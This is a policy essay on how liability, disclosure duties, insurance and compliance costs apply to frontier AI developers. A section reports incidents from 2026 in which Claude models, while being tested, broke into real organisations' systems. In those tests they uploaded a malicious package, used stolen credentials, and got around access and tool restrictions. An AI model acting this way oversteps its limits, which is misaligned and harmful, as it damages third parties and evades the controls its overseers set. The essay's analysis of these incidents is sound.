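Economists have found an exception in which judgment-proof companies take too much care. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* explains that this can happen in models where precaution makes an accident less likely, but argues that it cannot where precaution only makes the accident smaller. The exception arises because a company that goes bankrupt has in effect spent its victims' money on precaution, since they would otherwise have collected it. In the example above, $3 million is too small a part of $500 million for this to matter.

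### Harm that victims do not notice

Victims sue only if they know they were harmed and can show who did it. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) describes the traditional rule that a defendant is liable only if it is more than 50% likely to have caused the harm. Suppose investigators find that an attacker used one of three AI models to write the program that locked a hospital's records, and each is equally likely. No developer meets the threshold, so none pays, and each can predict this. Courts have sometimes made each company pay in proportion to the likelihood that it was responsible, which would restore the developers' incentive to prevent such harm if the court could estimate those likelihoods.

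Another remedy is to raise the damages a company pays when it is caught. If victims successfully sue half the time, courts can double the damages. But this does not work against a judgment-proof company, which could not pay the original $10 billion, let alone $20 billion.

Until 2026, the argument that AI harm could go unnoticed was mostly theoretical. Then, on 30 July that year, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability.

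In one of the tests, Claude mistook the real internet for a simulation and uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fortune (2026) reported that the package was available for about an hour and reached 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude obtained credentials from it and used them. In another test, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. According to Anthropic, none of the affected organisations had noticed before it told them.

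This is good evidence for the third premise. An organisation that doesn't know about a break-in can't sue over it, and these victims found out only because the developer looked through its own records and chose to tell them. The developer could trace the harm, so a duty to keep records and notify victims would address the problem more directly than a duty to publish a safety framework. The incidents are not evidence for the first two premises, because the damage was small and Anthropic could easily have paid for it.

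### What developers know

Supporters of regulation should be most careful with the fourth premise. In Shavell's comparison, a company's greater knowledge is a reason to prefer liability, because the company can choose the right precautions while the regulator would be guessing. The premise supports a duty to disclose, which gives the knowledge to people who lack it, but it is a poor argument for letting officials write detailed technical standards.

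Developers don't know everything about their models either. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observed that developers often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Until recently, governments found out about new models when companies announced them, unless a company chose to tell them earlier. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes Anthropic's explanation that companies test a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". A testing duty makes a company find out things it might prefer not to know. Fear of a lawsuit may not do this, because a company that hasn't looked for a danger can at least tell a court that it was unaware of it.

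Anthropic's later account of the July incidents shows how long it can take to explain why an AI model caused harm. In September, Anthropic identified two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. The company had described both faults before, in forms it considered less serious. It also brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic had the models, the records and the staff, but still needed more than a month and outside help to explain the incidents.

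A further report followed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

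Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude told a police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact and that the behaviour was much less severe than in July. It briefed the White House, notified the agencies and restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. IANS reported that the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

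The October report supports the fourth premise, since outsiders depended on Anthropic for nearly all of this information. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and so gave less detail than usual. That is reasonable, but readers cannot check the judgment that the impact was minimal, whereas a regulator with a right to see the full record could.

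The July break-ins also complicate the case for mandatory testing, because they happened as a result of a developer's tests for dangerous abilities. A law that required more companies to run hacking tests without also requiring secure places to run them could cause more break-ins.

### The race between developers

Suppose the $3 million precaution from the earlier example also takes three months, and two rival companies are about to release similar models. Both could pay for the full $10 billion harm, so the precaution saves each of them $9 million. But a company that waits while its rival goes ahead loses $100 million in sales to that rival.

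If both companies wait, each gains $6 million. If only one waits, it loses $94 million and the other gains $100 million. Each company makes more money by going ahead, whatever its rival does, so neither waits, even though both would be better off if they both did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that made both companies wait would solve it, but liability doesn't, because they already expect to pay for all the harm they cause.

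The example leaves out the customers, who would have to wait three months for both models. If the delay cost them more than $12 million in total, the law would do more harm than good. That could easily be true when the danger is a 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion, but it is less likely when the possible loss is $1 trillion. So the race argument can justify a shared delay only if the possible harm is large enough, and it supports cheap precautions more readily than slow ones.

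The best-known evidence that developers feel this pressure is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Senior executives also signed, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and the statement had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

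Unusually, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories were still a small minority of the companies' staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* cites a count, based on staff totals from LinkedIn, of about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

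These people know the pressure at first hand, but they also have an interest in how others see it. "We cannot stop unless everyone does" is a convenient belief for a company, and an established company may benefit from a slowdown that also binds its challengers. Companies' actions are better evidence, and they suggest that competition makes it difficult, but not impossible, to slow down alone. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* links a weakening of Anthropic's safety policy to competition, though the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, thinks the company's commitment was a "veneer of safety" to begin with. However, Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had at least partly halted to fix severe problems with its models' behaviour.

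A private agreement between the companies would be legally risky, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties. A statute avoids that problem but covers only companies within its jurisdiction. Jason Wolfe, another signatory from OpenAI, wanted to begin with stronger domestic disclosure rules, but warned that "transparency alone won't solve an international race". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among developers that no lab can risk slowing down alone. A country that fears its rivals faces the same problem, which is why opponents of regulation also use the race as an argument.

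### Precaution and permission

Critics often describe early safety duties as an application of the precautionary principle. In its mild form, the principle means that uncertainty about a serious danger does not excuse failing to guard against it. In its strong form, it means that innovators must show a product is safe before selling it. The opposing idea, permissionless innovation, is that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that the law should deal with harms as they appear.

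Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is one of the best-known advocates of the second view. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" model with America's "try-first" one, and argued that the European model treats entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" of some theoretical future crime. He credited American leadership in computing to decisions in the 1990s that left the internet largely unregulated, and blamed regulation for the weakness of Europe's digital economy. He also warned that a patchwork of state AI laws would damage the United States in its race with China.

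The charge of presumed guilt is fair against licensing but much less fair against SB 53, which lets a company release a model without anyone's approval. The history is also inconclusive, because Europe differs from the United States in many ways besides regulation, including its investors and its divided markets. The internet companies of the 1990s could make mistakes and correct them because a failed website did not threaten to kill thousands of people. "Try-first" is good advice when errors are easy to reverse, so the disagreement still depends on the first premise.

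The evidence for that premise is still indirect. Models can break into real systems, but none has caused a catastrophe on the scale the frontier laws describe, and researchers disagree widely about the chance that one will. Some critics of the companies also doubt that catastrophe should be the priority. Khlaaf argues that Anthropic has focused too much on it and too little on present harms such as chatbots' ordinary errors. She objects to the choice of risks, though, and her argument could just as well support broader duties than the frontier laws contain.

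Thierer also argued that states could police harmful uses of AI afterwards with laws that apply to everyone, and suggested a general distinction between developing AI and using it. Existing law covers the person who locks a hospital's records, but it works less well when that person is anonymous or abroad. The July incidents are a stronger objection to his argument because the harm came from development itself, with no misuse and no user yet to prosecute.

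Thierer supports some oversight of frontier models. He wanted Congress to override state rules on them and to give the federal testing body, CAISI, responsibility for their safety and security, with more authority and money if necessary. His disagreement with supporters of the federal bills is therefore narrower than his language suggests, and is largely about who should act and how much a developer must prove.

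Leaving everything to the courts can also discourage innovation. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that because courts make mistakes, a careful company may decide not to enter a market where it might still lose a huge lawsuit. The government can reduce that risk by setting a safety standard in advance and reducing the penalties for companies that meet it, or in some situations removing their liability. Whether this would help AI developers depends on the quality of the standard, because a bad one would protect companies from lawsuits without making them any safer.

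### Too early or too late

A more practical objection is that legislators may act before they know what works. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

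Singer and colleagues describe a version of this for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that an early response may lock in policies that don't work, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge's concern about waiting is that the technology becomes entrenched, whereas the concern here is that harm may occur before anyone responds.

Early rules can entrench the wrong practices. For example, a rule that applied only from release onward would have missed the July incidents. Companies would still have spent money complying with it, and officials might have believed they had dealt with the danger. Once firms have built departments and auditors have built businesses around a rule, some of them will resist replacing it.

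But waiting doesn't guarantee better rules. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the reasoning behind "Pacing the Frontier". It found evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but much less understanding of how far this would speed up AI or what risks would follow. It still favoured some preparation, both because the direct risks could be serious and because disruption might provoke a political backlash. Legislators who act during a backlash may choose poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres, which could be worse than an imperfect rule adopted earlier.

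Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI laws, that favours duties with review dates, definitions that officials can update and orders that expire unless renewed. It also favours starting with the duties that do the least harm if they turn out to be mistaken, such as reporting. An unnecessary report wastes some staff time, which is a much smaller harm than a ban that could keep a useful model from millions of people.

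### Can disclosure supply the missing evidence?

The main reply to the evidence dilemma is that some duties produce evidence, and Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 on this ground. On this view, it can't be too early to require disclosure, because a report is more useful when less is known.

This is a strong argument, but companies report mainly what the law requires. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories were most worried about automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases for information about it. The first transparency laws do not focus on measures of progress in this area. Legislators could add such measures, but they would need to know what to ask for, and the disclosures were partly meant to teach them that.

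Even when companies publish their test results in full, a good result today may not predict how a model will act in a situation that nobody thought to test. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the statement as Xerxes wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

If catastrophes are rare, five or ten years without one would also give observers almost no way to tell whether AI companies were safe or lucky. Suppose each frontier company has a constant 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Observers would need about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe to rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence. With eight companies, that would take about 375 years.

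Useful evidence therefore has to come from near misses, such as a model that leaves its test environment but does little damage. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt, which is a serious weakness because it excludes many of the events regulators could learn from before a disaster.

More evidence won't settle the argument unless people agree on what it would have to show. After the 2026 incidents, supporters of stricter duties could point to models breaking into real systems, and opponents could point out that the damage was small. Legislators could reduce this problem by writing some triggers for stricter duties into a disclosure law. For instance, the law could require outside inspection after a second escape from a company's test environment. Companies would then know the triggers in advance, and legislators would not have to restart the whole debate after each report.

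## Making developers pay for the harm their models cause

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than write new safety rules for AI. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that AI will be safest if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports few precedents on how careful a developer must be, and no settled answer on whether the developer or the user should pay when a model causes harm.

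In a longer version of the hospital case, a large developer trains a model, and a startup fine-tunes it into a tool for finding flaws in software. One of the startup's customers uses the tool to break into a hospital's systems and lock its records. Doctors who can't see a patient's history give her a drug she is allergic to, and she is permanently injured. The customer is plainly liable, but is anonymous and probably abroad. The hospital may owe her damages if its security was poor. Her lawyer also considers suing the startup and the developer, which are easier to find than the customer and more likely to have money.

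### Proving carelessness

The usual claim is negligence, which in the United States is mostly a matter of state law. The patient has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to hurt someone. People usually owe one to strangers their own conduct puts at risk of physical injury, but they are much less often responsible for preventing someone else's crime. Most American courts have declined to hold drivers liable for leaving their keys in the car when a thief later ran someone over, though some have made exceptions where theft was especially likely. The developer will argue that it made a general tool and that the attacker created the danger. This argument is weaker for the startup, because it chose to build a tool for finding software flaws and decided whom to sell it to.

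A defendant breaches the duty by taking less than reasonable care. Judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose checking customers' identities would have cost the startup $50,000 a year and cut the annual chance of a $20 million attack by one percentage point. The checks would have prevented an expected $200,000 of harm a year, so skipping them looks careless.

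The comparison is much harder to make for the developer. An essay in Noema explains that AI developers are liable under current law only if they failed to take well-established precautions that the plaintiff can prove would have worked. Few precautions are well established because the field is so young, and the companies hold most of the evidence about them. Safety frameworks should help, since the patient's lawyer can compare what the developer did with what it promised.

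Causation has two parts. The patient must show that the attack would probably not have succeeded without the model, which is difficult if the attacker could have used another tool. She must also show that her injury was a foreseeable result of the developer's carelessness. Someone else's deliberate crime can relieve the developer of liability, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the developer's conduct careless. If the developer's own tests had shown that the model could attack hospitals, the developer would have a harder time arguing that the attack was unforeseeable.

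If a cyberattack on a hospital injures a patient, her injuries count as damage, but the hospital's lost income may not, because many courts refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. Victims could therefore bear much of the cost of an ordinary cyberattack even if the developer was careless.

A court might hold that the developer owed the patient no duty, that the startup's changes were the real cause of the harm, or that the attacker's crime relieved both the developer and the startup of liability. The startup is more likely than the developer to lose in court, but less likely to be able to pay.

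Lawyers disagree about how far AI requires new law. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses the term "technological exceptionalism" for the common view that opaque and unpredictable models defeat the usual rules on causation. In the hospital case, though, most of the difficulties come from the number of people involved and the intervening crime, and courts have long dealt with both. The model's opacity makes the evidence more expensive to gather.

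### Treating the model as a product

Under product liability, the patient would have to show that the developer's product was defective, but not that the developer was careless. Bystanders as well as buyers can bring such claims.

She would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product. American courts have often treated software and information as services, which these rules do not cover. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that courts are beginning to change their approach. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, for example, a judge allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot developer to proceed, but did not rule that the chatbot was defective. A volunteer who publishes a model for free might also escape these rules, which generally apply to people in the business of supplying products.

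The patient would probably claim a design defect. In many states she would have to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented her injury at an acceptable cost, such as training the model to refuse to write attack code. This is close to proving negligence and would require similar evidence and expert witnesses. She could also claim that the developer failed to warn the startup that fine-tuning could remove the model's safeguards.

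The developer's best defence is that it supplied a component and the startup changed it. A supplier is generally not responsible for a sound component that someone else builds into a dangerous product, unless the supplier took a substantial part in designing that product. A later modification can also release the original manufacturer, particularly if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. But fine-tuning is the normal way to adapt a model, and a developer that publishes instructions for it can hardly claim it was unforeseeable. The startup sold the finished tool, so it would have to defend the whole design.

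A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would remove some of these uncertainties. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would make developers liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects present when the system was deployed. The bill also covers deployers, the businesses that put an AI system to use, if they substantially alter or misuse it. So the startup would be liable for a danger it introduced, and the developer for one that was there from the start. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee also limits unfair contract terms that companies use to try to avoid liability.

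### Liability without fault

Strict liability goes further, because the patient would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. American courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, that remain dangerous even when people do them carefully. A demolition company must pay for a neighbour's broken windows however carefully it set the charges.

A judge could in principle treat training or releasing a frontier model the same way. But most uses of a general-purpose model are harmless, so the comparison with explosives is far from obvious. The patient would also still have to prove causation, and the developer could still argue that the attacker's crime, rather than any danger in the model, caused her injury.

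The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets out a model law that would impose strict liability. It would apply only to frontier models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only when they killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm could come from one event or add up over any 12 months. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when developers hold the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift responsibility to smaller companies.

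Under this proposal, the patient could sue the developer without proving fault if the attack on the hospital counted as significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Otherwise, she would have to sue under negligence or product liability law, which the proposal leaves in place. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, each would be liable for the whole amount, and they would divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

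The startup would be exempt from strict liability, and the developer could not use a contract to make the startup pay. This protects small companies, but in the hospital case it also protects the company that turned a general model into a hacking tool. It could also be hard to decide whether a business like Cursor should be treated as the developer or the startup, because it used far more computation on its model than a typical downstream developer.

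### Weil's argument

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is a leading advocate of making liability the main tool for AI safety. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to make companies answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. His broader argument, developed over several years, starts from the idea that companies take too many risks when other people suffer the harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that the prospect of paying later for harm gives a company reason to look for dangers before release.

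Weil thinks negligence law provides too little of this incentive. Courts usually look at whether the developer skipped a particular precaution. They rarely consider whether it should have trained the model at all, waited six months or paid for research into a precaution that did not yet exist. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whatever precautions it took, so it has a reason to consider every way of reducing that harm, and a regulator would not have to know which way was best.

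One objection is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. If a model helps a university discover a drug, the developer may earn only a subscription fee, while patients and the drug's maker get nearly all the value. A developer that paid for every harm but collected only a small share of the benefits might hold back models that would do more good than harm. This is a good reason to be careful about strict liability for ordinary accidents. The objection is weaker for catastrophes, where even a very useful model may not be worth the risk.

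Weil also thinks courts will be able to identify the responsible company. In a reply to critics, published by the Institute for Law and AI, he argues that harm from AI is likely to be fairly concentrated and traceable to particular systems and their developers and deployers. The July 2026 break-ins only partly support this, because although Anthropic could trace what Claude had done, the victims had noticed nothing.

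The largest problem for any liability rule is a catastrophe so severe that the company cannot pay for it, or that leaves no working courts. Weil agrees that existing tort law falls short here. He proposes that courts award punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss, when a company causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. A simplified version of the award is

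D = (p × H) ÷ n

where *p* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, *H* is its cost and *n* is the yearly chance of a near miss that ends in a successful lawsuit. Suppose a developer's practices carry a one in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a one in ten chance of a near miss that does $1 million of damage. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million a year. An award of $1 billion after each near miss would make the developer expect to pay the same amount, and it would pay while it was still solvent.

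The formula's weakness is that nobody can measure *p*, the chance of a catastrophe. The award should be $100 million if that chance is one in 100,000, but $10 billion if it is one in 1,000. Expert witnesses could defend either figure, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. An award ten times too high could bankrupt a careful company.

Near misses and catastrophes may also have different causes. A developer could avoid most lawsuits by stopping its models from breaking into small companies' websites, while doing nothing about a rarer and worse failure. Courts would therefore also need to estimate how much preventing the smaller harm would help prevent the larger one, and reduce the award when it would help little.

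Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or reckless disregard for others, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would satisfy the Constitution. The award in the example is 1,000 times the compensation. A legislature could drop the malice requirement, and might replace the award with a civil fine, but it could not overrule the Court's constitutional limit.

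Large awards for near misses could also lead companies to hide them. Anthropic found the July break-ins in its own records, and a company facing a billion-dollar award might decide not to search its records. Any such system would therefore have to require companies to keep records and report incidents, with penalties severe enough that companies would expect to lose more by hiding an incident than by reporting it. Even the Trump administration has moved in this direction. Eastland reports that the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies in October to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences.

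### When the model acts without instructions

In the hospital case, someone decided to commit a crime. But an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, might hack the hospital as a step towards some innocent goal. Stanciuc reports that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is difficult to establish when an agent acts by itself. In the same article, Weil warned that nobody might be legally responsible for an agent's act, even if it would be a crime for a person. The patient could still sue for negligence, but her lawyer would have to show what the developer or user should have done differently.

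Members of Congress have proposed several ways to close this gap. Republican Josh Hawley called for new rules at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. His position differs from that of the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This standard is close to negligence, so a court would still have to decide which limits were reasonable.

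A week later Lori Trahan, the House sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. A developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. The patient would no longer need to prove that the developer took too few precautions, which is probably the most expensive part of her case.

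According to Hashim and colleagues, the liability rule in the SAFE AI Act draft covers models' unintended actions against third parties. Its scope depends on whose intention counts. If an action is unintended whenever the developer did not want it, the rule could cover the customer's attack on the hospital. If the user must not have wanted it either, the rule would cover an agent that broke in on its own, but the patient in the original case would have to sue under existing law. Developers of open-weight models would find the narrower reading easier to accept, since they cannot choose their users.

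These proposals would add to safety duties instead of replacing them. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) describes plans for the new Congress that include both company liability and independent testing of advanced systems.

### Insurance companies as regulators

A legislature could require developers to buy liability insurance, so that victims would have someone to collect from. The insurer would have its own reasons to make the developer safer. It could inspect the developer, charge more for risky practices, refuse cover or make the developer pay the first part of each loss.

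Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that no longer pays for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses more than make up for this carelessness. Insurers have sometimes achieved this by enforcing safety codes and paying for research. In other cases they have cut prices to win customers, or encouraged companies to meet requirements only on paper and hide information.

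Trout finds that insurance has the most room to improve safety where companies would otherwise take too little care. He thinks this is true of frontier AI, because developers may be unable to pay the damages they owe, compete intensely for customers and have overconfident founders. He expects insurance to improve safety more for catastrophes that hurt outsiders than for small accidents or harm to customers, because outsiders can't put pressure on a company by taking their business elsewhere.

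These conditions create only the potential for safer behaviour. Trout recommends realising it through a law that requires a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. The insurer should specialise in AI and have no competitors, so that it has no reason to lower its standards to win business. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' disasters and have a reason to insist on their safety. Trout also recommends that the law forbid developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout finds that insurance works best when the law makes one party liable without proof of fault, because the insurer then knows whose behaviour to watch.

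Trout does not expect this arrangement to appear without government action. It would give one insurer considerable power over who can build frontier models. A mutual owned by the established companies might set terms that a new competitor could not meet, or treat its owners leniently. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

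The main practical difficulty with insurance is setting the premium. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of claims, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes because no frontier model has yet caused one. Douglas adds in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that models' opacity and unpredictable failures make it hard for insurers to judge what harm is foreseeable and who caused it. Insurers do cover other rare disasters, including nuclear accidents, so a lack of past claims does not rule out coverage. But a premium based on a guess is a poor guide to which precautions are worth paying for.

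### What smaller developers fear

A startup has good reason to fear open-ended liability. If the patient in the hospital case wins $20 million and the startup has $5 million, the judgment will put it out of business. In some states she could collect the whole award from either defendant, even one that was only slightly at fault. The cost of a defence can seriously damage a startup even if it wins. Investors know about the liability risk when they decide whether to fund a company.

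The same fear can support making the original developer pay. If the developer is not liable, the loss falls on whoever is further down the supply chain. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is sceptical of expansive tort liability but questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks of AI systems. A startup that only uses a model may be better off under strict liability for frontier developers than under the present rules.

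Open-weight developers object instead that they cannot control what others do to their models after release. Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal, a developer that released weights in January 2027 would be liable until January 2032 for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from models that other people built on those weights, possibly years after the release. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, raised a similar objection. Liability could still influence whether developers release weights, which they do control, but it could not make a downloaded copy safer.

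Courts are also slow. A case like the patient's could take years to reach trial, by which time the developer would have replaced the model several times. Juries in different states might reach opposite results on the same facts. Many cases would settle privately, so other developers would not learn from them what the law requires. In the meantime, cautious companies might avoid making useful products while reckless ones carried on as before.

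Foreign defendants would add to the delay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. A local patient who received false advice would have a fairly clear claim against the company, but the American developer's responsibility would be unsettled. An American patient hurt by a product built on a Chinese open-weight model might win in court but have no practical way to collect damages.

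### Limits, safe harbours and a single payer

A cap on how much a company could owe would make liability easier to insure and less frightening for small firms. But it would leave the worst-hit victims without full compensation and weaken the incentive to prevent the largest disasters. The $3 million precaution discussed earlier cuts the chance of a $10 billion loss from 0.1% to 0.01%. With a cap of $1 billion, it would save even the richest developer only $900,000 in expected damages, so no developer would buy it to reduce its liability. In effect, a cap makes every company judgment-proof by law. A cap is easier to defend for startups whose products could do only limited damage, or if a regulator separately requires the precautions that the cap makes unprofitable.

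A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a standard set in advance. The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation considers offering developers immunity in return for audits and disclosure. The RISE Act, a Senate bill, would offer developers conditional immunity for errors that arise when professionals such as doctors use their products. Developers would still be open to claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside that professional use, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki.

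A company in a safe harbour knows what it has to do, and a startup could spend its money on meeting the standard instead of on lawyers. But the company also loses most of its reason to do more than the standard requires, even if it learns of a danger that the drafters missed. The patient might also get nothing from a developer that passed its audit, however bad her injuries. Legislators could soften this by letting compliance create only a presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could overturn with strong evidence. Companies would have less certainty, but they could not ignore a danger they knew about. That seems better than full immunity while safety standards are still immature.

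Channelling means making one party in the supply chain responsible for all the harm. Under the international nuclear conventions, for example, victims claim against the plant's operator, not its suppliers. Tran considers this a possible model for AI, along with shared compensation funds like those for vaccine injuries. Victims would know whom to sue, and startups would not each have to insure against the same disaster. A fund could pay people even when nobody could prove which model caused the harm, but it would give developers little reason to take care unless riskier companies paid more into it. If taxpayers contributed, they would be subsidising a private industry's risks.

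The difficulty with channelling is choosing who should pay. The developer of a hosted model keeps control over its use, so it is often the right choice. But if a startup fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells it as a hacking tool, the startup may be the last company able to prevent an attack. If the law makes the original developer pay anyway, the startup loses much of its reason to be careful, and the developer's only sure protection is not to release the weights. Letting courts decide in each case who could best have prevented the harm may be fairer, but it returns the parties to years of unpredictable litigation.

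## What compliance costs startups and their investors

Startups also object to the cost of obeying safety rules, which they would pay even if nobody sued them. The most influential version of this objection comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that calls the young companies it speaks for Little Tech. The firm and Y Combinator, which funds and advises very new startups, both belong to an advocacy coalition called the American Innovators Network.

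### The fixed-cost argument

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company has to read the statute, write the safety plan and hire the auditor whether it has ten customers or ten million. Suppose a rule costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a startup that takes in $10 million, and 0.02% for a company that takes in $10 billion. If both had a 10% profit margin before the rule, the startup goes from a $1 million profit to a $1 million loss, while the large company's profit falls from $1 billion to $998 million.

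Compliance takes staff time as well as money. Matt Perault, who heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that startups, unlike large companies, can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to deal with complicated rules. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, the investor Guido Appenzeller describes startups of about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with any knowledge of law. He says that writing an impact report would slow such a company substantially, and that its board may have to discuss whether to stay out of a regulated market. If one of the seven spent half the year on compliance, the company would lose about 7% of its working time.

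Investors respond to these costs before a startup pays them. Suppose a fund can put $10 million into a company that has a 10% chance of returning $110 million. The expected return is $11 million, so the investment is barely worth making. If the company needs another $2 million for compliance, the fund would be paying $12 million for an expected $11 million, and it declines. Legal uncertainty can also deter investors. The coalition's campaign page *Stop the RAISE Act* warned that vague definitions of harm would discourage investment, and a group of New York venture capitalists raised their own concerns in a letter to legislative leaders, published by Empire Report (2025).

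The last step in the argument is that established developers face less competition if fewer startups get funding. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, predict a more concentrated market and fewer choices for consumers. On another of its pages, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, the coalition argues that sweeping rules impose "crushing costs on startups" and entrench the largest players.

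The arithmetic is correct, and it would hold for almost any rule that applies to every company. Some compliance costs grow with the company, since a developer with ten models has more to test than one with a single model. But they would have to be a thousand times higher for the larger company to burden both equally. The weaker assumption is that both companies have to pay the $2 million at all.

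### Which costs reach a startup that the law does not cover

The objection combines four costs, and a startup outside the scope of a law can escape some of them.

| Cost | Example | Does it reach a startup the law does not cover? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct compliance | Writing a safety framework or paying an auditor | No |
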